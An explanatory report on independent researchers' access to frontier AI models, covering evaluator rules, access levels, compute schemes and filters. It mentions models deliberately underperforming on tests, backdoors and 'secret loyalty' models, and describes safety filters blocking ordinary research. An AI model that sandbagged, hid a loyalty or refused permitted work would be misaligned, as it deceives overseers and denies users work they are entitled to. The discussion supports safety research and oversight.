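| Versions of the model | Those the tests need, including the one with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The most capable released version, and the matching one with the fewest safeguards |
| Deeper access | Activations, gradients and the model's written reasoning, where appropriate | The model's written reasoning, if available |
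| Resources | Adequate compute, information and engineering support | Free access |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No set period |
| Selection | The company appoints qualified evaluators | The company publishes criteria and assesses applications |

A company can skip outside evaluators both before and after release if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them before release if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. After release, the Code calls for an "adequate number" of evaluators but sets no minimum, so a company could argue that two are enough.

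The Code defines an independent evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the developer for funding, operations or management, and reaches conclusions free from the developer's control, so a lone academic could qualify. To test a model before its release, evaluators also need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets they see.

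METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it easily fits this definition. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer probably wouldn't. Some contracts let a company approve what an evaluator publishes, as Anthropic's do in the first of its three tiers. These are harder to classify because the definition covers control over an evaluator's conclusions, and a company could leave the conclusions unchanged but block their publication.

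The Code has more direct rules on publication after a model's release. A company can't delay or block the publication of findings for more than 30 business days (six weeks) after it learns of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would make the risk materially worse. It also can't train its models on an evaluator's tests without permission.

### AL1, AL2 and AL3

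Charnock and colleagues proposed access levels to specify what the Code means by "appropriate". Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, filters switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, how well safeguards perform, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
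| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests, settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of training data, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

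The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Charnock and colleagues accept that others may match the levels to the Code's standards differently.

AL1 is meant to match best practice, which the Code defines as what developers already accept. But some outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's 2025 models, which is less than AL1's minimum time, so a company could match its competitors and still fall short of AL1. The paper also says that AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests, yet it gives them the same minimum time as AL2 evaluators.

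Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide AL2 today. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's deepest methods on a closed model. OpenAI has since taken a step toward such testing with its November agreement with Goodfire.

### How limited access hides a capability

Wider access reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability. Suppose a model completes a difficult step in a cyberattack in 20% of attempts when it doesn't refuse. The released version refuses 95% of the time, so it succeeds in 1% of attempts. If rate limits allow an evaluator 20 attempts with the released version, there is an 82% chance that all of them fail (0.99²⁰). The evaluator might then report that the model can't complete the step.

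With 20 attempts on a helpful-only version, an evaluator has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of missing the capability. They would need about 440 attempts for the same reliability on the released version.

The 1% success rate is still useful because it is roughly what a casual user could achieve. But anyone who stole the weights or found a reliable way around the refusals would have a model that succeeds 20% of the time. Evaluators need access to the model both with and without refusals to tell a weak model from a strong one with good safeguards.

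Extra attempts help only if the failures are partly random. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly could fail all 440 times. An evaluator with AL2 access could fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which sometimes brings out a hidden ability. With AL3, the evaluator could also check the model's activations for signs that it is holding back.

AL2's token probabilities also make rare behaviour easier to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 0.1% of the time, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With token probabilities, the evaluator can see the 0.1% chance in a single response.

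Wider access can also prevent false alarms. Evaluators with more time can repeat a test that gave a surprising result, and those who know how the company ran its own tests can work out why their results differ from the company's.

### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers have reason to be cautious about outside evaluators. An evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor. One who fine-tunes a model and sees how its filters respond will also learn ways around the safeguards, and these would help an attacker if they leaked.

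Evaluations take staff time too, because someone has to set up secure access, supervise it and answer questions. They can also delay a release. Twenty business days is four weeks, and Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in this industry. A developer can avoid the wait by giving evaluators an earlier version of the model, but the results may not apply to the version customers get if the developer keeps changing it.

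Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation. They may be right, but they don't estimate what these methods would cost.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, look at the security risks in more detail. Their paper, which RUSI published with support from Google, draws on three workshops and contributions from 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. It lists seven risks:

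- theft of a working copy of the model
- theft of enough know-how to build a similar one
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- access that stays open after an evaluation ends.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an attacker could remove safeguards or hide a backdoor. They rate ordinary prompting among the safest, though someone could still use a model's answers to train an imitation. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative. The actual danger also depends on the set-up, since an evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy can't alter the model that customers use.

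There is little evidence that evaluators themselves have caused harm. The paper's examples include an employee accused of stealing secrets from Google, a contractor's unprotected folder, and criminals who misused Claude. The clearest case involving approved researchers was in 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with outsiders and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Those researchers could download the weights, which an evaluator using an API can't do.

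Hurel and colleagues propose specific protections for each risk. Developers would keep weights in secure environments that don't allow exports, and logins would expire automatically. Evaluators would go through a security assessment before getting access, and contracts would set a deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities to the developer. Contracts could also protect good-faith researchers from liability.

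For the field as a whole, the paper recommends a common vocabulary for access levels, shared standards for granting and ending access, and regular updates as companies and evaluators share what they learn from security incidents. The paper itself borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 but puts the model's raw reasoning and system prompt in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. Without a common vocabulary, two organisations could sign a contract for "AL1 access" and expect different things.

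Most of these protections seem sensible, but they suit established evaluators best. A university group with two researchers may struggle to pass a security assessment designed for an organisation like METR. Companies could avoid much of this problem by setting lower security requirements for people who only need to send prompts.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Some useful testing needs no special access, only permission to break the usual rules. To find out whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop someone from getting help with malware, a researcher has to try to jailbreak it, which means tricking it into ignoring those safeguards. Companies' terms have generally forbidden this.

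Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Companies could ban researchers who broke their terms or take legal action against them, and some researchers had lost access after reporting flaws. These terms can deter researchers even if a company rarely enforces them. For example, a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account may choose a topic that doesn't put that account at risk.

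In July 2023, several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses. By February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, some companies paid researchers who found security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to people who studied safety more broadly. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for that protection in March 2024.

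They wanted a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects people who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules. It would stop a company from suing them or closing their accounts over their research. Company promises and US Justice Department policy already give some protection to researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software. A law would be stronger than a promise, which the company could withdraw.

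A safe harbour would protect what researchers can already do with the access they have. It wouldn't give them a helpful-only model or switch off any filters, so it complements a right to access but can't replace one.

The Code ties protection to conduct, so criminals can't gain it just by claiming to be researchers. Its signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure and don't intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. Someone who sells a jailbreak to criminals would clearly fail these conditions. But a company that sees only a suspicious prompt can't know why the user sent it, so it will sometimes suspend a researcher by mistake. Researchers would need a quick way to appeal.

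This promise is an important change since Stanford HAI reviewed the companies' policies, but it probably covers only evaluators to whom a company has given access under the Code. A researcher who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account would be unwise to rely on it. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets cybersecurity researchers and lets them use models that refuse less, but Hurel and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover other kinds of testing. A general safe harbour would help more people than either change, because companies wouldn't have to choose them first.

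### Whether governance and strategy researchers qualify

None of these rules gives governance or strategy researchers a right to use a model for their own work. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access. The Code reserves free access after release for evaluators, "to facilitate post-market monitoring" of systemic risks. The company decides which applicants to accept, and the measure gives rejected applicants no appeal.

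The Code's wording leaves some room for governance research. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, and the Code's examples include "risks from concentration of power" and risks to democratic processes. If a developer decided that its model posed a systemic risk of this kind, a political scientist could reasonably apply to test whether the model would help an official rig an election.

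The Code also lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. The strategy researcher from earlier might therefore get access to test how well a model predicts what governments did in past crises. The results would also show how far to trust the model as a game master. But the Code offers no support for using the model to run 300 scenarios about 2030 and advise governments on the results, because that is not an evaluation of the model.

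An economist has a slightly better claim, because the Code lists 11 example methods for monitoring a model, one of which is to support "scientific study" of its effects with academics and civil society. But a company can choose other methods.

In the United States, state lawmakers have turned to audits, including in Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 auditing laws. An audit requirement gives auditors access but doesn't extend it to researchers in general. It helps governance researchers mainly if the auditor's report is public and covers more than the company's compliance with its own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it did not make them hire any.

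The Code also offers little to governance researchers who need information more than model access. Signatories send the EU's AI Office detailed reports on each model's risks, the decision to release it and the access outside evaluators had. The public gets only a summary, and only when one is necessary for dealing with systemic risk. The company can remove commercially sensitive details from it. The experts who led the drafting have recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A review would be a good time to let researchers read the full reports under a duty of confidentiality.

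## Public and philanthropic compute for researchers

Researchers who can't get what they need from a developer can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. No company has to approve the project or the paper, but the researchers need processors, and universities have far fewer than AI companies do. Governments and philanthropists pay for some of the compute that universities lack.

### How far universities are behind

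*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) estimated that companies had more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities. In one week that year, Princeton said it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 GPUs, then the best available, and Meta said it would buy 350,000. Academics who had any GPUs typically had one to eight.

Under recent contracts, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If a GPU costs $2.50 an hour to rent, that is enough to rent about 1.7 million GPUs around the clock. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the UK's most powerful public computer, has 5,448, or about 1/310 as many. The UK government paid £225 million for it, roughly what Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI every three days at full capacity.

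The true ratio could be half or twice as large, because SpaceXAI may charge a different price and newer chips do more work in an hour. Anthropic also uses much of its compute to serve customers, so the gap in research compute is smaller. The gap is much larger for an individual academic, since thousands of people share Isambard-AI.

The UK plans to expand its public AI compute at least 20-fold by 2030, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. The government announced the plan in January 2025, so public compute would have to grow about 82% a year for five years. If companies expand their compute faster than that, researchers will fall further behind.

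### What 5,760 GPU-hours can do

Most public schemes award GPU-hours, which the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time they run. Eight GPUs running for 30 days use 5,760 GPU-hours, which would cost $14,400 to rent at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, or $23,040 at $4.

The table gives estimates of what this much compute could do. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (weight) for each token. The estimates assume that a GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical speed.

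| Experiment | GPU-hours | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 13 | Yes, many times over |
| Run the strategy simulation on an open-weight model | 60 | Yes |
| Train a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 160 billion tokens | 5,300 | Once, if nothing goes wrong |
| Train a model up to the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 6.9 million | No, it needs about 1,200 times as much |

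A team that lost three quarters of its award to failed runs could still fine-tune more than 100 versions of the first model. That is enough for a good safety experiment, such as training models to hide an unwanted behavior in different ways and testing which detection methods find it. But a grant of this size is too small for outsiders to study how a frontier model develops its abilities during training. Reaching the EU compute threshold would take about 53 days on all of Isambard-AI.

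The estimate for the strategy simulation assumes that an eight-GPU server can read 20,000 tokens a second and write 2,000. Even if the server were ten times slower, the simulation would use only about a tenth of the award. A strategy researcher therefore doesn't need a large compute grant, but may need an engineer to set up the server.

Memory can be a tighter limit than GPU-hours. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each hold 640. Researchers could compress the model to half a byte per parameter, but this can change how it behaves, which is a drawback if they want to study its behaviour. A researcher who wants to run the largest open-weight models needs to know how many GPUs a scheme offers at once, as well as the total GPU-hours.

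### Working with open-weight models

Researchers who have a model's weights on their own server can fine-tune it or alter its internals without a special agreement with the developer. They also don't risk losing an account, though the model's licence may still forbid some uses.

Downloaded weights stay the same until the researcher changes them, so another team can repeat the experiment years later. But a company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade a model's answers if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but a researcher whose experiment had triggered it could have published false results without knowing.

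The main drawback of open-weight models is that they lag behind closed models. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills. It may differ for other skills, and it is larger if you compare open-weight models with closed models that companies have not yet released.

A lag of this size does little harm to much safety research. A method for spotting deception in a model's activations takes months to develop, and if it works on a recent open-weight model, its inventors have good reason to ask a developer to try it on a closed one. The method may not transfer, because developers train their models differently. The lag matters much more for early warnings. By the time an open-weight model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, closed models may have had that ability for six months. Outsiders should still test the open-weight model, since anyone can download it and remove its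 safeguards.

Researchers also can't use open-weight models to find out whether Claude's filters work or whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. To study a company's products or conduct, they still need that company's cooperation, or at least an ordinary account.

In strategy research, the lag matters more for harder tasks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, a model four to seven months behind could manage tasks 38% to 57% as long as the best model can. That gap hardly matters for the actors in the strategy simulation, so a sensible researcher might run those on a public computer and pay for a closed model to do the rest.

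### Three public schemes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) mainly give researchers time on computers. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives them both computer time and money.

| | NAIRR | AIRR | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity or budget | Up to 1,360 recent GPUs, plus older ones and company donations | 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI, plus the Zenith computer | £27 million |
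| Who can apply | Researchers at eligible organisations in the US | Researchers at UK universities, companies and other organisations | Universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent teams worldwide |
| Award | Computing for up to 12 months | 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, or up to 1.4 million for science projects | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with computing credits |
| Topics | AI methods, AI for science, interpretability, security and trust | AI research, with large awards for science | Alignment and control |
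| Projects | More than 800 since 2024 | About 1,000 in Isambard-AI's first year | About 60 |
| Status in late 2026 | Open, and moving from a pilot to a long-term programme | Small awards open, large call closed in July | Closed |

#### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million to run the scheme for five more years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for a single website, user support and coordination between the organisations that provide the computers. It won't buy any GPUs, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

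*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a slide deck by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100-generation GPUs. Some of these systems also serve other research programmes, so NAIRR's users get only a share. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it. A committee then matches successful projects to computers.

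NAIRR is more open to governance and strategy researchers than most developers' programmes. It accepts projects from any academic field, provided they have an AI component and everyone working on them belongs to an eligible organisation in the US. Reviewers give priority to projects on a list of topics. In 2024, the list included "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). The 2026 list instead has interpretability, security and trust, which cover much of the same technical work, but neither list includes laws or institutions.

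NAIRR can provide access to AI models as well as GPUs. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies offering model services, and said the scheme gives out tokens and credits. A political scientist at a US university could therefore request access to a closed model and have public reviewers judge the request. This is probably the most useful thing any of the three schemes offers for the strategy simulation.

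Companies still have some influence, because every organisation that provides resources has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded computers can ask to stay hidden from the companies, but a critic of OpenAI who wants OpenAI's models can't. Donations can also stop, and in January, Amazon's and Google's cloud services and one of Nvidia's were "on pause". NAIRR does protect publication well, because it requires researchers to make their results openly available.

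#### The AI Research Resource

The UK's easiest option is AIRR's Gateway route, which awards up to 10,000 GPU-hours. That maximum is worth $25,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour and is enough to run eight GPUs for 52 days. A member of staff quickly reviews each application and puts it into one of three tiers. Top-tier applications get compute first, with priority for newcomers and a partial lottery if there isn't enough. UKRI says successful applicants should get access about a month after they apply.

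Reviewers ask whether a project uses AI in a novel way, who will benefit, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy, missions "or other relevant policy priorities". The suggested topics include AI-assisted simulation and hypothesis generation. The strategy simulation could plausibly qualify, especially if it dealt with a government concern such as cyberattacks. A study critical of the government's own AI policy would be harder to present as supporting government priorities.

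Think tanks, unlike universities, may also have to fund part of the project from other sources. If a small organisation outside academia uses the award for a feasibility study, the compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. An award worth $25,000 would therefore have to be part of a project with at least $35,700 in eligible costs, and the organisation would have to find the other $10,700.

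Larger awards have moved towards science. Until January 2026, a middle route offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours for AI research in general (UKRI, 2025). Its topics are now part of the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which had 8 million GPU-hours to award, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. The call's priorities are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A technical safety team could apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and tools, but governance research does not clearly fit any of the priorities.

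Applicants to this call review up to five of each other's proposals. The organisers group applicants so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. Having applicants do the reviewing is cheap and fast, but the scientists who review a proposal on an unusual subject may not see its point. Officials make the final decision and can pause a project if the country urgently needs the computer.

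#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project accepts applicants from anywhere in the world and can pay for salaries as well as compute. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, about 7.5% of the applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. With £27 million available, the average grant would be about £450,000.

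A project must help stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or help design systems that don't attempt them. This rules out most governance and strategy research, but the scheme will pay for social science that bears directly on alignment. The winner closest to governance research is a team of economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study which rules and incentives would keep deployed AI systems in check.

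OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. An independent panel assesses full proposals, but the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025) says each funder may also score them by its own criteria. A developer could therefore favour research that helps its products, though the range of public and philanthropic funders reduces this risk.

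The AI Security Institute had planned another round for summer 2026 but has since closed applications. It says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In October, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It hasn't said how much of this, if any, will go to outside researchers.

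### Philanthropic grants

A single grant from a private funder can cover GPUs, access to closed models and staff. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

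Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and offers grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Many of the areas suit work on open-weight models. For example, researchers could plant a hidden flaw in a model to see whether standard safety training removes it, or read a model's activations for signs of harmful intent. The smallest grant would buy 20,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. Applicants could also request only API credits, and Open Philanthropy hoped to decide some of these requests faster than usual.

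The area closest to strategy research was "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a high bar for this work and advised applicants with other options to avoid it. The warning was fair, because good conceptual work is hard to recognise from a proposal, but it shows that strategy researchers can struggle to get funding even from funders who care about their subject. Open Philanthropy directed governance researchers to a separate call for proposals.

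The technical call closed on 15 April 2025, though Open Philanthropy accepted a few late applications until July. Researchers now need another source of funding.

A recent call by the Astralis Foundation suited governance and strategy research much better. It offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI development safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, with a final decision within eight weeks (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). Even a $100,000 grant would pay for about 60 runs of the whole strategy simulation at the API prices used earlier. But the call covered only that theme and closed on 23 October 2026.

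### Whether public compute is worth the money

The best argument for public compute is that it lets people study AI without a company's permission. Klyman and colleagues think well-resourced academics could be more neutral judges in policy debates that company lobbyists now dominate. Konwinski wants a "research commons" that would pool public and philanthropic money and give independent researchers compute on the scale of a frontier developer. He accepts that it wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards safety methods that companies overlook.

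A public computer can be cheaper than renting at $2.50 per GPU-hour, but only if researchers keep it busy. Isambard-AI's purchase price comes to about $1.60 per GPU-hour if it runs for five years and is busy 80% of the time, or about $3.20 if it lasts four years and is busy half the time. Electricity and staff may add to both figures. There seems to be enough demand, since every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

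Demand for free compute doesn't show that all the projects are valuable, though. The university's examples range from dementia research to cameras that detect illness in dairy cows. These may be excellent uses, but they do little to reduce outsiders' dependence on AI companies. For that purpose, the relevant measure is how much public compute goes to studying AI itself, and neither national scheme reserves a share for it.

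Getting an allocation takes longer than renting a GPU online, but the wait can be as short as a few weeks. The UK's large call closed on 17 July 2026 and allowed projects to start on 24 August. In the US, someone who applies to NAIRR by the 15th of a month usually hears by the end of the next month, then waits one to three weeks for access. In 2024, NAIRR aimed to decide by the end of the same month. It now also offers start-up awards of up to three months on one system, with a decision within two weeks. Closed calls are a more serious delay, because a researcher with a good idea in November 2026 can't apply to the Alignment Project or for a large UK award.

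Old hardware limits some experiments more than others. Dahan and colleagues list 472 Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model from 2017. Each has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, which is poor for running large models but fine for teaching or for studying tiny networks built to illustrate one idea. The UK has been replacing its equipment faster. In October 2026, Zenith replaced Dawn, AIRR's older Cambridge computer. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) describes the investment in newer AMD chips that preceded the switch.

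A shortage of people may be a bigger problem than old chips. Neither national scheme pays researchers' salaries, and an award worth $14,400 does little for a team that can't afford an engineer. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by Granted, which sells grant-writing software, reports that the NSF has cut its planned graduate fellowships from nearly 2,600 to 1,500 while expanding access to computers.

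Public compute is therefore a good investment for technical safety research, which needs deep access to models and can tolerate a lag of a few months. Governance and strategy researchers would usually gain more from cash and API credits. The UK's largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is worth $3.5 million at $2.50 an hour. That would pay for more than 2,000 runs of the whole strategy simulation on the best closed model.

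## Strategy researchers and the gap in model access

A strategy researcher with a large enough grant can buy thousands of simulations, but only on a model whose developer is willing to sell access. The model's safeguards may still block some of the researcher's questions. Forethought, a small research group in Oxford, has run into this problem.

### What Forethought studies

Forethought is a non-profit, funded by private donors, that studies how the world should handle a transition to superintelligent AI. Its *About us* page lists 13 staff, nine of them in research roles.

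According to Forethought's *Careers*, the group has so far worked on how much AI could speed up research and industry, what problems would follow, how someone could use AI to stage a coup, and whether improving the future deserves as much attention as preventing extinction. It is also interested in what rights to give AI systems and who should govern resources in deep space.

Developers could sell almost none of this research, and some of it is awkward for them. For example, someone planning a coup might train a model with a "secret loyalty", so that it serves one person while appearing to serve everybody, and a developer's own staff would be best placed to do that. But developers don't always avoid the subject. Forethought has worked with frontier companies on ways to audit models for secret loyalties.

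### How AI could do part of the work

Besides the scenario simulations described earlier, Forethought has sketched a forecasting tool. A user asks something vague, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this into several precise questions, looks for comparable past cases, searches for recent information and estimates probabilities. Forethought thinks current systems forecast about as well as strong human forecasters. Developers can score each forecast once the outcome is known and train on the results. Researchers can also give a model only information from before a certain date and ask it to predict what happened next.

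Another proposed tool would read a news story, compare it with a database of people and organisations, and list possible motives with the evidence for each. A researcher studying who is gaining power over AI could use this every day. Forethought admits that generating plausible explanations is much easier than telling which one is right.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) advises researchers to start by automating tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current models. Literature searches fit this description well, unlike deciding which question matters most. The paper also argues that small delays could matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly. A delay of a few months might mean that a tool for managing a danger isn't ready when the danger arises.

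### What happened with Claude Fable 5

In a comment on *Model access for third parties*, a Forethought researcher wrote that Fable 5 had blocked their work "reasonably often" in about five days of use, although they were only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. They were sure they weren't triggering the safeguards on hacking or AI development, and suspected the biology filter in some cases but not all.

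Another user asked Fable about a Forethought paper's claim that the human brain is "undertrained", meaning that it learns from too little data for its size by the standards of language models. The system immediately switched to Claude Opus, a weaker model. A third person who tried to reproduce the problem got an explanation of the paper, but a safeguard stopped Fable when it began to write about spiking neural networks, which imitate the way brain cells fire. The same topic caused no trouble in Claude Code or through the API.

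We can't tell from one researcher's impression how often this happens, but Anthropic confirms in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its biology filter was very broad. The company says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. When a classifier (a small AI system that detects certain topics) detects biology, a weaker model answers instead. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests.

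A second filter covers AI development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the system card as limiting help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems for training large models. The post argues that the line between this and other AI research is very blurry. Forethought studies how fast AI could improve itself, so some of its questions are likely to fall near that line.

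At first, users couldn't see when the second filter was limiting an answer. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It made the limits visible, but warned of more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Visible limits are much better for researchers, who might otherwise mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best attempt.

An occasional block can ruin a simulation, even though it would only be a nuisance in a conversation. Each run of the strategy simulation makes 180 calls to a model. If a hypothetical filter blocked 2% of calls at random, only about 3% of runwould finish without a block. If an improved filter blocked 0.3%, 58% would finish. The actual rate would probably be far higher for a scenario about an engineered pandemic than for one about trade.

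### The argument for model access parity

Cleo Nardo argues in *Model access for third parties* that closing the model access gap should be one of the top priorities for outside safety groups over the next 6 to 12 months. Nardo's "outsiders" include evaluators, safety researchers and groups like Forethought, but not the general public or rival companies. Nardo defines "model access parity" as a gap small enough that outsiders would rather work 20% faster with the models they have than switch to the ones insiders use.

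Nardo expects outsiders to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labour, and thinks this labour would be useful whatever problems turn out to matter most. The labour would be worth much less if outsiders could buy only inferior models. Outsiders had nearly equal access until recently, and Nardo thinks it will be easier to keep that access than to regain it.

A commenter adds that most good safety researchers will probably be outside the leading company when their work matters most, because even if they work for a developer, a competitor may have taken the lead. The leading company might also restrict its best model to a small group of its own staff.

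Nardo lists five causes of a gap, with the most serious first.

| Cause | How outsiders lose out | Nardo's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The best models stay inside the company or go only to selected partners | The most serious cause |
| Delay | Outsiders get a model months after staff do | Delays grow as governments become more involved |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusals block outsiders but not staff | Probably minor, but could become serious within a year |
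| Cost and rate limits | Outsiders can't afford as much use, or can't get it | Manageable if companies charge no markup |
| Fine-tuning and similar methods | Staff can adapt models to their own tasks | Probably minor |

Nardo seems to have underestimated how much safeguards hinder outside safety researchers. The post says none had complained about refusals, but several did in the comments. One said cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their team's work on controlling AI. Nardo hoped companies would solve such problems by checking users' identities and relaxing the filters for trusted people. Anthropic now does this for security and life science professionals, but strategy researchers don't fit either group.

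Companies withholding models from the public has been less of a problem than Nardo feared, at least so far. Nardo wrote in late June, when the public couldn't buy access to the strongest models, and gave roughly a 10% chance that this generation would be the last sold to the public. Since then, outside researchers have used both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 through public APIs. Nardo also thinks that AI systems better than human AI researchers will more likely than not stay inside companies until they have built superintelligence, but nobody can test that prediction yet.

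Fine-tuning might matter more to strategy researchers than to others. Developers adapt their models to tasks such as coding, and Nardo accepts that policy and conceptual work may benefit less. But Nardo doubts that giving outsiders the same training tools would fix this. He suggests that outsiders build tests of the work they care about and ask developers to train models for it.

### How Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners

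Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a model withheld from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic didn't plan to put it on general sale. Instead, Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before other developers had models that could exploit them.

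Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. That would average $2 million each across about 50 organisations, or 2,000 times the usual $1,000 grant to a safety researcher.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). New partners had to meet security requirements, and for all of them a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

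The choice made sense for a project meant to protect software. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. But Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and by withholding it because of one dangerous skill, Anthropic also withheld it from people who wanted it for other work. Forethought could have had excellent security and still not qualified, because it doesn't make software that millions of people depend on. Anthropic listed "safety testers" among its priorities for later rounds, but not strategy researchers.

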